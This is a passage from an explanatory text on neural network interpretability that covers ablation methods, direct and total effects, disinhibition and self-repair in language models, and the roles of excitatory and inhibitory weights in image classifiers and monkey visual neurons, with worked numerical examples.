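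Setting a unit to zero also has a drawback, because the unit may rarely take that value. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, argue that any ablation both removes information and gives later layers activations unlike those in training. They ablated half of the neurons in the attention layers of Mistral 7B, a language model. Its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from about 60 per cent to 51 per cent when each activation was replaced with its most common value, about 50 per cent with mean ablation, 48 per cent with zero ablation and between 18 and 27 per cent with resampling. The resampled values came from random characters, random tokens and generated text, so the low scores may not apply to resampling from well-matched prompts. In an image model, the difference between zero and mean ablation was too small to distinguish from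 noise.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three kinds of ablation on one scale. They gave language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, with otherwise identical wording. If a neuron's activation is *a*(*x*) on one statement and *a*(*x*′) on its partner, replacing it with the value *v* corresponds to a dose of

λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ, where *m* = (*a*(*x*) + *a*(*x*′))/2 and Δ = *a*(*x*′) − *a*(*x*)

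A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between the statements, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. Suppose the activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Then *m* = 2 and Δ = −2, so zero ablation is a dose of 2(2 − 0)/(−2) = −2. It supplies evidence that the statement is false, twice as strong as the evidence from the real false statement, rather than just removing the evidence that it is true. If the activations were 3 and −3, zero ablation would remove the evidence exactly. Zero ablation can therefore be a different dose for different neurons, and even for the same neuron on different inputs.

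### Direct effects, total effects and disinhibition

An ordinary ablation lets the change spread through the rest of the network, so it measures the total effect. To measure the direct effect, we ablate the unit but hold everything between it and the target at its intact value:

total effect = *y*(intact) − *y*(unit ablated)

direct effect = *y*(intact) − *y*(unit ablated, all units in between held at their intact values)

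A unit's direct and total effects can have opposite signs. In the five-unit network, unit A had a direct effect of +1 on the logit T and a total effect of −1.

Disinhibition is the case where a unit raises its target by inhibiting something that inhibits the target. Consider a chain of three units. A has an activation of 1, and the other two are

*B* = ReLU(3 − 2*A*)

*C* = ReLU(4 − *B*)

| Condition | A | B | C |
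|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A set to zero | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| A set to zero, B held at 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B set to zero | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The ablation effect of A on B is 1 − 3 = −2, and that of B on C is 3 − 4 = −1, so both are inhibitory. The total effect of A on C is 3 − 1 = +2, so A is excitatory for C even though both weights in the chain are negative. In the third row, C is 3 again when B is held fixed, so the direct effect is zero and all of A's influence on C passes through B.

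Disinhibition requires an active inhibitor. If another unit lowers B's sum by 4, B is zero with or without A, so A has no effect on C, which stays at 4. The product of the two weights is still (−2) × (−1) = +2, so the weights show only that disinhibition is possible.

In a language model, the direct effect on a logit is easy to calculate, because the logits depend on the sum of everything that the layers have added to the stream. Most models first divide this sum by a measure of its size, σ. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, show that if σ keeps its intact value, the direct effect of a component with output **o** on the logit of word *t* is

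(**o** − **õ**) · **u**ₜ / σ

where **õ** is the replacement output and **u**ₜ is the word's column in the output matrix, including any learned scaling. Many studies report only this quantity, since it doesn't require running the network again.

Later layers can undo a direct effect even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the stream over about 100,000 tokens of text, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven families of language models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's vector tended to point partly against that of the layer just before it, with an average similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart did not oppose each other this way. Changing the size of one layer's output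 changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion. The pattern was missing from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. In the OLMo models, which have public training checkpoints, it was absent early in training and grew as training continued. A component that directly raises a word's logit may therefore raise it much less after the next layer's correction.

### Weights that matter and weights that do not

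Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tested whether large virtual weights matter in a transformer small enough to take apart completely. It has a single layer with four attention heads and 1,024 MLP neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and about 2.9 million parameters. They left out the usual rescaling of the stream, so every path through the model is a fixed product of matrices. To get units easier to interpret than neurons, they also trained a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the MLP using 4,096 features, only some of which are active at a time.

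Turner and colleagues calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits, about 331 million. The residual stream has only 256 dimensions, so these weights cannot all vary independently, and making one connection useful can create another that has no use. They call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, and they measured irrelevance and harm separately.

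*Effectiveness* is the size of a weight's effect on the output probabilities, in either direction. If **a** is the list of amounts that the weight adds to each logit and **p** the list of output probabilities, then

effectiveness = ½ E[Varₚ(**a**)]

Varₚ is the variance of these amounts when each word counts in proportion to its probability, and E is the average over the training text. The formula approximates how much the output distribution would change without the weight. For a weight *w* from a source with activation *s* to the logit of a single word *j*, it becomes

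½ *w*² E[*s*² *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)]

A large weight can therefore be ineffective if its word is always implausible when the source is active. With *s* = 1, a weight of 1 to a word with probability 0.5 has an effectiveness of 0.125. A weight of 3 to a word with probability 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.00045, nearly 280 times smaller.

*Helpfulness* is the average rise in the model's loss, its prediction error, when the weight is removed. For a weight to a logit, removal changes the loss on each token by

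log(1 − *p*ⱼ(1 − *e*^(−*sw*))) + *sw* (the last term only if *j* is the correct word)

A positive average means the weight was helping. The first term is negative whenever *sw* is positive, because removing support for one word leaves more probability for the others. A positive weight to a word that is never correct in that context is therefore always harmful.

Turner and colleagues looked at how the model completes ACETYLCHOLINE, where the token "E" has to follow "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit belongs to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight is excitatory for "utions", and every time it changes the output, it makes the prediction worse. It persists because it hardly ever changes the output, with an effectiveness about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN". When they sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of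 size, "E" rose to second place behind "T", another common continuation.

The prediction of "E" is also integrative, in that no single path determines it. The direct path gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because "E" scores fairly well on all three.

A weight's size sometimes indicates whether it is helpful. One feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest positive weights to the pieces that make up Chinese characters and its strongest negative weights to tokens such as "European", and most of its large weights are helpful. Across the whole model, however, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Effectiveness was a better guide than size. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective ones were all helpful, and in each family of weights they were at least ten times as effective as any harmful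 weight. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed.

Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, from 3.38, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss far more. The model was still not simple, because 47.6 per cent of a random sample of 7,765 weights had a positive average helpfulness, which corresponds to more helpful virtual weights than the original model has parameters. Turner and colleagues suspect that the solution is a better set of features, since no way of ranking these weights is likely to do much better.

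One feature shows what effectiveness adds to a reading of the weights. It is strongly active only on newline tokens, mostly in code that declares one item after another. Its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text, but attention brings in a second position signal that almost exactly offsets the first. Together the two signals are roughly constant, although the weights alone would suggest that the feature responds to position. The direct weight from the newline token is positive but small, and the feature's strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens, such as runs of spaces.

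Earlier tokens that are typical of code, such as "public", excite the feature through attention. Newlines and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of this excitation, which is enough to activate the feature on a newline. On other whitespace, the negative direct weights raise the amount of attention input required, so the feature usually stays off. The feature is therefore specific to newlines mainly because of inhibition.

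A gradient-based estimate would have missed this, because the inhibition matters most when the feature is off and the gradient is zero. Turner and colleagues therefore passed the sum through the nonlinearity again with the weight's input taken away:

Δ*f* = *f* − JumpReLU(*f*_pre − *sw*)

*f*_pre is the feature's sum and *f* is its activation. JumpReLU keeps a sum that exceeds a threshold and sets any other sum to zero. With a threshold of 2, an attention input of 5 and a direct input of −4, the sum is 1, so the activation is 0. Without the direct input, the activation would be 5, so Δ*f* = 0 − 5 = −5.

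### A sign read backwards

Even a careful ablation leads to the wrong label if the researcher reverses the order of subtraction. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of individual cells. He chose 120 features found by sparse autoencoders, set them to zero one at a time in data from 200 cells, and measured how every feature in later layers changed. He counted a pair of features as connected if the change was large compared with its variation between cells and had the same sign in more than 70 per cent of them. He found 52,116 connections and labelled 80.1 per cent of them inhibitory.

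His formula subtracts the intact value from the ablated one. A negative result means that the later feature became less active when the earlier one was removed, so the earlier feature had been supporting it. By the usual convention, these 80.1 per cent are excitatory, and the remaining 19.9 per cent are inhibitory. Kendiukhov's own explanations fit this reading. He writes that later features depend on information from the removed ones, and he attributes the minority to the release of later features from suppression, which implies that the removed features were inhibitory. The same correction applies to scGPT, a second model of gene activity, where he labelled 65.5 per cent of connections inhibitory. His measurements stand, but they show that excitation dominates in both models.

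Some of the apparent inhibition in the corrected figures could still come from the autoencoders, which keep only the 32 most active features at each position. If an ablation pushes one feature out of this group, another can enter it without any change in the input that drives it. The source features were also the ones that best matched known biology, so the proportions may differ for other features.

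### When the rest of the network compensates

In self-repair, later components change their output to offset an ablation. McGrath and colleagues studied it in a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual prompts such as an athlete's name followed by "professionally plays the sport of". They expected removing a layer to do at least as much damage as losing its direct effect alone, since later layers would also lose an input they rely on. In most cases, removing the layer did less damage than that.

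McGrath and colleagues found two reasons for this. After they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often added more to the predicted word's logit, which they named the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers normally lower that logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a layer that directly adds 2 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.6.

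Removing a unit can change a target by less than the unit's direct effect, even when no other unit takes over its role. Suppose unit U adds 3 to a target T and also activates unit V, which lowers T by 2. T is 3 − 2 = 1 in the intact network and 0 without U. U's direct effect is +3, but its total effect is only +1, because removing U also removes the inhibition it causes through V.

Suppose a backup unit, W = ReLU(3 − 3U), replaces V and adds its activation to T. When U is active, W is 0 and T is 3. Removing U raises W to 3 and leaves T at 3, so U has no total effect. Removing only W also leaves T unchanged, because W is already inactive. Both units look irrelevant when tested separately, but removing them together lowers T to 0.

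In a well-known example, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to someone. The right answer is "Mary", and the attention heads that promote the right name are called name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that the correct name normally leads the other by 2.57 logits, and that ablating the three main name movers reduces this lead by only 0.28 because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Ablating all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as expected from their separate effects.

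*MURANO* (2026) obtained an even more misleading result from the same three heads. Replacing any one of their outputs with its output from an altered prompt lowered the correct name's lead more than the same change to any other head. But mean-ablating all three together raised the lead from 3.484 to 3.520, an ablation effect of −0.036. Taken at face value, this result would make the heads that supply the answer slightly inhibitory for it. The two tests differ in both the replacement values and the number of heads removed, so comparing them can't show how much of the discrepancy is due to self-repair.

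To find such backups, *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures the size of each head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed, and ranks heads by the increase. A randomly chosen backup head outranks a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that uses only the intact model. The ranking uses the size of the effect without its sign, so researchers still have to check whether a head it finds is excitatory for the answer.

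Ahmad and colleagues argue that most compensation requires no reserve, and that it is the removal of an opposition that was there all along, as with V. In each of four language models, they found one or two neurons that carry just over half of the model's judgement that a statement is true or false. They changed these core neurons by graded doses and measured how much other components supported the correct judgement. A component that switches on only when needed should stay level at first and then rise. Instead, the contributions followed a straight line:

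contribution = own + γλ

Of 81 components downstream of the core, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, meaning that they supported the judgement more as the core's signal weakened. For example, one neuron in Google's Gemma model opposed the correct judgement in the intact model, with a contribution of −2.1, but reached +3.9 as Ahmad and colleagues weakened and then reversed the core's signal. The fitted lines also predicted most of the variation at doses not used in the fit. The proportion of opposing components may not be typical, because the researchers tested a single task and picked the components for their links to words about truth and falsehood.

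Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each kind of response adds. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, they split the fall in the correct name's lead exactly:

fall in the lead = direct contribution removed − released suppression − response of other components − change in normalization

The released suppression comes from heads that lower the logit of a word the model already predicts, which is called copy suppression. Removing the ten heads that contributed most to the answer in GPT-2 XL caused the rest of the model to restore 0.97 logits. Released suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, the response of other components for 0.51, and normalization for the rest. So released copy suppression alone can't account for self-repair in this model. The other components might still be responding linearly, as Ahmad and colleagues describe,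 but a single ablation can't show whether they are.

The amount of self-repair also depends on the model. Gupta and colleagues compared six sizes of Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order, removing from each model heads with a direct contribution of 0.5 logits. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, so the correct name ended up slightly further ahead than before. In the largest, with 12 billion parameters, the lead fell by 0.38 logits. Judged by total effect, heads with the same direct contribution would therefore look slightly inhibitory in the smallest model and clearly excitatory in the largest.

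The components that compensate can change from one input to the next. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated one head in a small Pythia model and looked at the tokens where self-repair was strongest. No single last-layer neuron ranked among the top ten compensators on more than 16 per cent of these tokens.

The effects of single ablations may also fail to add up for reasons other than compensation. In a follow-up to his work on Geneformer, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), Kendiukhov removed features in pairs and triples. His redundancy ratio, which is 1 for a single feature, fell to 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples. Removing features together did less damage than the sum of their separate effects, the opposite of what happened with the name movers and their backups.

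### A change in loss is not a change in activity

Many ablation studies measure only how much worse the model becomes, which shows whether a unit is useful but not whether it excites or inhibits anything. Suppose a model is choosing between two words with equal logits, and a unit adds 1 to the logit of one of them, raising that word's probability from 50 to 73 per cent. If the word is correct, the loss falls by 0.38, from 0.69 to 0.31. If it is wrong, the loss rises by 0.62, to 1.31. Removing the unit lowers the word's logit by 1 in both cases, but if the word is correct about 62 per cent of the time, the changes in loss cancel and the average loss stays the same.

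In the model that Turner and colleagues studied, the excitatory weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful, and the inhibitory weights that keep the newline feature off on other whitespace are helpful. Similarly, the fall in Mistral's accuracy when Pochinkov and colleagues ablated half of its attention neurons does not show how many of those neurons were excitatory.

### The evidence for a role

A claim about a unit's role must specify the replacement value and the order of subtraction, as well as the target and the inputs. For the three-unit chain, a complete claim would be that A is excitatory for C when A is 1, because setting A to zero lowers C from 3 to 1, and that the effect passes through B, because C stays at 3 if B is held at its intact value during this ablation. The weights from A to B and from B to C make this route plausible, but the ablations are needed to confirm it.

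In a large network, a unit's average effect is rarely enough to establish its role, since opposite effects can cancel. If zero ablation and resampling from matched inputs give effects of opposite sign, the role depends on the baseline, and any claim about it has to state which baseline was used. If the direct effect is large but the total effect is small, researchers should ablate the unit again together with the components that responded to the first ablation. Ablating randomly chosen units of the same kind in the same way shows how large an effect to expect by chance. Gradient-based estimates can narrow down the candidates, but inhibition that keeps its target switched off shows up only when the inhibiting unit is removed.

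For an integrative role, the experimenter has to change the unit's inputs instead. To test whether a unit's activation *h* depends on two inputs jointly, we can switch each of them on and off and calculate

*h*(1, 1) − *h*(1, 0) − *h*(0, 1) + *h*(0, 0)

This is zero if the inputs simply add up. For *h*₁ in the XOR network it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and for *h*₂ it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

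## What do positive and negative weights do in image classifiers?

Many units in an image classifier respond to something a person can recognize, such as a curve or a patch of texture. This makes it easier to see what a unit's positive and negative inputs each contribute. Researchers in the Circuits project gave the first detailed answers, published in 2020 and 2021, by analyzing InceptionV1, a classifier from 2014.

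### Fine texture on one side

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond when a patch of the image has fine texture on one side and coarse or no texture on the other. This often happens in photographs where a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. Each unit responds most strongly to a dividing line at a particular angle, and together the units cover every angle.

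The fifteen detectors get most of their strong inputs from the same two groups of units in earlier layers. One group responds to fine texture and the other to coarse texture, largely regardless of its orientation. Each group excites a detector when its texture appears on one side of the patch and inhibits it when the texture appears on the other. The detectors differ mainly in where these positive and negative weights lie. A convolutional network repeats each unit at every position in the image, so copies of the same fine-texture unit can excite a detector from the left and inhibit it from the right.

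A simplified detector shows what the negative weights contribute. Let *F* be the activity of the fine-texture units and *C* that of the coarse-texture units, on the left (L) or the right (R). A detector for fine texture on the left is then

ReLU(*F*_L − *F*_R + *C*_R − *C*_L)

We can compare it with a detector that has no negative weights and uses a bias of −1 as a threshold instead:

ReLU(*F*_L + *C*_R − 1)

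| Image patch | *F*_L, *F*_R, *C*_L, *C*_R | With negative weights | With a threshold only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine left, coarse right | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Coarse left, fine right | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine on both sides | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine on both sides, three times as strong | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |

The threshold works as long as textures have their usual strength. When the texture is three times as strong, the detector without negative weights responds more to a uniform patch than to its target pattern. Raising the threshold to 3 would prevent this, but the detector would then miss the target pattern at normal strength. With negative weights, texture on the right subtracts as much as texture on the left adds, so a uniform patch gives zero at any strength. The unit therefore responds to a difference between the two sides, which a monotone network cannot do.

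In the next layer, these detectors mainly excite boundary detectors that match their angle. They inhibit other units where a boundary would interrupt an object that should be continuous, so the same detector can provide evidence for one shape and against another.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* also reports similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet, always about 30 per cent of the way through the network. In each of the three networks where the researchers analysed the incoming weights, they again found a fine-texture group and a coarse-texture group with nearly opposite weights, so the arrangement is not unique to InceptionV1. However, they inferred the role of the negative weights from their pattern and did not remove them to see what changed.

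### Curves and their opposites

InceptionV1 also has curve detectors, each of which responds to curves that bend in a particular direction. Researchers on the same project recorded one detector's input sum, before ReLU, across a large set of images. The sum averaged about −200 and was above zero in only 11 per cent of cases. When it was close to zero, the image usually contained straight lines or no curve. The most negative sums came from images with curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the preferred direction. These curves therefore lower the sum more than the absence of a curve does, as we would expect if they inhibit the unit.

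This inhibition can correct a fault in the earlier layers. The curve detectors one layer back respond strongly to their preferred curve and weakly to the opposite one, but the later detectors don't respond to the opposite curve. Suppose one earlier unit outputs 10 for an upward curve and 3 for a downward one, and a second unit does the reverse. A later unit with a weight of +1 from the first and −1 from the second receives 10 − 3 = 7 for an upward curve and 3 − 10 = −7 for a downward one, which ReLU sets to zero. Without the negative weight, it would output 3 for the downward curve.

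*Curve Circuits* (2021) tested an explanation of this kind by building curve detectors by hand. The researchers worked out the algorithm from InceptionV1's weights, then set the weights of a new network to implement the algorithm's main ideas. The hand-made units responded much like the trained ones to synthetic curves of many sizes and orientations. The match was only approximate, but it shows that the algorithm is enough to produce a curve detector. Later work with sparse autoencoders found additional curve detectors in InceptionV1 that fill gaps between the orientations covered by single neurons.

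Inhibition can also make a unit selective for size. ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain's Visual Neurons Actually Work* describes a small model of a dot-detecting neuron in V4, a middle stage of the monkey visual cortex. Four of the model's filters respond to the corner-like curves around a dot and excite the model neuron, while two respond to long edges and inhibit it. A small dot activates all four excitatory filters but barely affects the edge filters. A large dot spreads the excitation out and activates the edge filters, so the model neuron's response drops sharply. Whether the monkey's brain uses the same arrangement remains to be tested.

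### What ReLU hides

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, argue that a unit in an image classifier has an "inhibitory feature surround", a set of features that stop it from responding to images that would otherwise excite it. Explanations of image classifiers often describe a unit as a sum of parts, such as a rabbit detector built from detectors for ears, eyes and legs. The paper argues that such explanations leave out the role of negative weights, which make up about half of the weights in a typical network.

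Feature visualization, the usual way to picture what a unit detects, starts from random noise and changes the image step by step to make the unit as active as possible. To study inhibition, researchers can instead look for the image that makes the unit's sum as low as possible. This works well in the first layer, because the sum depends directly on the pixels and the most inhibiting image is the reverse of the most exciting one. In later layers, the two images often seem unrelated, and people can't learn to predict one from the other as they can in the first layer.

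Hamblin and colleagues attribute the difference between excitation and inhibition to ReLU. Sums of −2 and −200 both become zero, so how far a unit's sum falls below zero doesn't affect later layers. The image that inhibits a unit most may contain nothing that would have excited it, in which case there is no activation for the inhibition to prevent.

An image that strongly excites and strongly inhibits the same unit at once is more informative. Researchers call this a maximally tense image. In the simplified texture detector, a strong uniform texture is an example, since it adds 3 on the left and subtracts 3 on the right. The sum is zero, so the detector's output is the same as for a blank patch, which neither excites nor inhibits it. If we remove the negative weights, however, the detector responds to the texture but still does not respond to the blank patch.

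To see which parts of a tense image excite the unit and which inhibit it, we can split the image in three steps:

1. Run the image through the network and record the activations in an earlier layer.
2. Multiply each activation by the gradient of the unit's sum, taken before ReLU, and separate the positive products from the negative ones.
3. Generate one image that reproduces the positive contributions and another that reproduces the negative ones.

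For the uniform texture, this would give one picture with fine texture on the left and another with fine texture on the right. The gradient has to be taken before the ReLU so that it includes inhibition that keeps the unit off. Repeating the analysis over many images maps the different ways a unit can receive excitation and inhibition.

Hamblin and colleagues tested their account by disabling inhibitory connections, which they called "virtual lesions". Without their negative weights, units would respond wrongly to their tense images, so the inhibition matters for the images that later layers have to tell apart.

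A tense image, which excites and inhibits a unit at once, does not always show a meaningful contrast. Networks often represent more features than they have units, which is called superposition, so one unit may respond to both cats and cars. A later car detector that takes input from this unit also receives unwanted excitation from cats, and a negative weight from another cat-sensitive unit can cancel it. A picture of a cat is then tense for the car detector, but this tells us little about what distinguishes a car, because the negative weight is there only to correct for two features sharing a unit.

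### Pruning the two signs separately

Pruning is another way to measure how much a classifier depends on inhibition. For each of AlexNet's 1,000 categories, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) looked for the smallest part of the network that could recognize it (*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*). They scored every connection by its contribution to the category's output unit, removed the lowest-scoring ones, and measured how well the remaining circuit could replace the original output unit.

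The median circuit needed only 5.0 per cent of the connections to reach 85 per cent of the unpruned network's score on this measure. Moderate pruning often improved the score, and the median circuit peaked at 188 per cent of the unpruned score with 13.3 per cent of the connections left. Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle suggest that inhibition in the full network settles competition between pathways for different categories, so less of it is needed when most of the competing pathways are gone. The improvement fits that idea, but it could also come from removing excitatory connections that interfere with the category.

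Pruning contributions by magnitude alone can upset the balance between positive and negative ones. Suppose a unit receives ten contributions of +1 and twenty of −0.5, which add up to zero. If we remove the fifteen smallest in magnitude, all ten positive contributions remain but only five negative ones, and the sum rises to 7.5. If we instead remove half of the contributions of each sign, the sum stays at zero.

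Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026), in *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, therefore pruned positive and negative connections separately. They also adjusted how much they pruned from each layer, based on an estimate of how much further pruning there would increase the loss. The resulting 1,000 circuits used 6 per cent of the network and were 2 per cent more accurate than the unpruned network. The circuits were also sparser, more accurate and more consistent than those from earlier methods. Because the method included both changes, these results don't show how much of the improvement came from keeping positive and negative connections in balance.

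The circuits kept about 93 per cent of the weights in the first layer but only 5.2 per cent in the sixth. There, the median connection belonged to 3 of the 1,000 circuits, and many connections served almost only animate or almost only inanimate categories.

Signs also matter when researchers train a network that is sparse from the start. Such networks usually do worse than large networks pruned after training. Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues found in *Sign-In to the Lottery* that giving the remaining weights the correct signs is enough to close this gap, even if their sizes still have to be learned. However, those signs are hard to find without first training the large network.

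### Objects and backgrounds

Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce tested whether positive and negative weights tend to carry different kinds of visual information, which the studies above did not test. They used AlexNet, versions of VGG and ResNet, and other classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They measured sign consistency with the Dale index and then removed the positive or negative inputs to a unit to see how its preferred image changed.

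The average Dale index started close to 0.5 and rose during training. It was also higher in deeper layers. The networks differed in design, so the correlation between accuracy and the output layer's index does not show that consistent signs make a network more accurate. Accurate networks may simply have more specialized units, which strongly support a few categories and slightly oppose hundreds of others.

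To remove weights gradually, Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce ranked all the weights of one sign by size and set the largest to zero until they had removed a chosen share α of the total. If |*w*₁| is the largest weight in the set *S*, |*w*₂| the next largest, and so on, they removed the smallest number *k* of weights for which

(|*w*₁| + … + |*w*ₖ|) / Σ_{*w* in *S*} |*w*| ≥ α

If the positive weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1 and α is 0.7, this removes the first two, since 4 + 3 is 70 per cent of the total of 10. Measuring the share of total weight makes the results for positive and negative weights easier to compare.

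After each removal, they searched for images that activated the unit most strongly. An image generator turned a list of numbers into a picture, and an evolutionary search repeatedly varied the list and kept the versions that produced the strongest responses. The search needs only the unit's response, not its gradient, so the same procedure works for a neuron in a living brain. They used one generator good at textures and another that produces realistic objects, and made 20 images for each unit and condition.

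They compared the images in several ways. Other networks judged how similar the images were before and after the removal, and an object detector called YOLOv7 scored how clearly each one contained an object. The results for output units in 100 categories were as follows:

| Measure | Without positive inputs | Without negative inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Object no longer recognizable | Same object, different background and colours |
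| Similarity to the original image | Much lower | Slightly lower |
| Object score | Much lower | Nearly the same |
| Detail most affected | Coarse structure | Fine texture |
| Highest activation reached | Lower | Slightly higher |

Each unit had about as many positive inputs as negative ones, so the difference was not simply due to one sign being more common.

A similar division appeared inside the networks. In the intermediate layers, units with the most consistently positive outgoing weights responded to small, object-like features, while those with the most consistently negative weights responded to features spread over the background. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, for example, the positive group responded to parts such as snouts and eyes, and the negative group to sky and grass. In its first layer, however, the positive group responded to fine, colourless edges and the negative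 group to coarse patches of colour. At the output, by contrast, positive inputs carried the coarse structure, so a weight's sign does not correspond to the same level of detail throughout the network.

### Robust, unlabelled and tanh networks

Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce then repeated the experiment on networks trained in other ways. A network trained with SimSiam, which learns from images without labels, showed a slightly weaker version of the same division, so labels are not needed to produce it.

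The division looked clearer in versions of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, which are small changes to an image designed to cause mistakes. Removing the negative inputs in these networks often turned the background of the preferred images white. The more robust the network was, the more its preferred images changed when either sign was removed. At α = 0.7, the rank correlation between robustness and the change in similarity was −0.51 for positive inputs and −0.52 for negative inputs. Because these correlations are almost the same, the evidence for a sharper division comes from the images rather than the correlations.

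In a network with tanh units, removing positive inputs and removing negative inputs had similar effects. This is expected because the sign of a tanh unit's weights is only a convention. The result suggests that the division of roles between positive and negative weights depends on activations that cannot be negative. Tanh networks may still separate objects from backgrounds, but not by the signs of their weights.

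### The same test on monkeys

Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce also recorded from neurons in the monkey visual cortex, in V1 (where visual signals first reach the cortex), V4, and the inferior temporal cortex (IT, where many neurons respond to complex objects). They used the same image search, but with a neuron's firing rate in place of a unit's activation.

The researchers could not remove only the positive or only the negative inputs to a real monkey neuron, so they built models of the neurons. Each model predicted a neuron's firing rate as a weighted sum of the 4,096 units that feed AlexNet's output layer, fitted to the neuron's responses to 160 images. They removed positive or negative weights from 59 of these models and generated preferred images from the altered models. Removing positive weights changed the images more than removing negative weights did. Firing rates fell when the monkeys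 saw the images made without positive weights, but removing negative weights made little difference. Models with only positive weights also predicted the neurons' responses less accurately, so the negative weights carried useful information.

Another test of inhibition did not require removing weights from the model. If the background inhibits a neuron, the neuron should fire more when the area around its preferred feature is cleared, and it did. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce consider a loss of inhibition the likely cause. The recordings show that the background lowered the response, but not which cells or synapses were responsible.

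In earlier work, *Texture Segregation Causes Early Figure Enhancement and Later Ground Suppression*, Poort, Self and colleagues (2016) recorded from V1 and V4 while monkeys picked out a figure that differed from its surroundings only in texture. Compared with responses to a uniform texture, responses to the figure rose first, and responses to the background fell later. The background therefore had less influence partly because the brain suppressed its response to it. This differs from the background inhibiting a neuron that responds to the object, although both effects make the object stand out.

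### Does positive mean object?

It is tempting to conclude that positive weights represent objects and negative weights represent their context. Part of the result, however, follows from how the experiment works. Suppose the score for "dog" is

*s* = 2 × snout − 1 × sky

where both inputs are zero or more. The image with the highest score has a snout and no sky. If we remove the positive weight, any image without sky does equally well, so the search has no reason to include a snout. If we remove the negative weight, the snout stays but sky can appear behind it. The object would disappear without the positive input even if the negative input responded to cats instead of sky. Removing negative inputs also can't lower the highest possible score, since they only ever subtract from it.

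More surprisingly, removing the negative inputs mostly changed the background, which suggests that they respond mainly to backgrounds rather than to other objects, such as cats in the case of the dog unit. The most consistently negative units in the intermediate layers also responded to backgrounds. However, a background can be good evidence for an object, as water is for a boat, and a classifier trained on photographs where the two appear together may learn a positive weight for the background.

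The division also depends on which signs we count. In the output layer, adding the same constant to all of a unit's outgoing weights leaves every probability unchanged, but it can turn negative weights positive and change the preferred image for a single category's score.

A weight's sign alone does not determine whether it raises or lowers the network's output, since two negative weights in a row have a positive effect. Zimmermann and Loho account for this by splitting a ReLU network into two non-negative networks, one that raises the score and one that lowers it. For VGG16's "dragonfly" score on four photographs, the gradients of the two networks highlighted very similar parts of the image. The gradients should have looked quite different if all positive influence came from the object and all negative influence from the background. Four images cannot rule out a weaker tendency of this kind,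 and the split is only one way of separating positive and negative influence.

The sign of an input also doesn't show whether the unit that sends it is excitatory or inhibitory, since the same snout detector can be a positive input to "dog" and a negative input to "car". The experiments that removed a category's positive or negative inputs therefore do not sort the sending units into these two types. Comparing the most consistently positive and negative units in the intermediate layers comes closer, but it leaves out the many units with a more even mix of signs.

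Training may also adapt the features to the signs of the weights, rather than the reverse. Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) found that most weights in trained networks, including convolutional ones, keep the sign they received at random before training, and that the overall pattern of signs remains hard to distinguish from coin flips. For example, if the weight from a unit to the "dog" score starts out positive, training can keep that sign and make the unit respond to something useful for recognizing dogs. The persistence of signs is hard to reconcile with a Dale index that rises during training, unless the rise comes from a minority of weights or from particular layers, such as the output layer.

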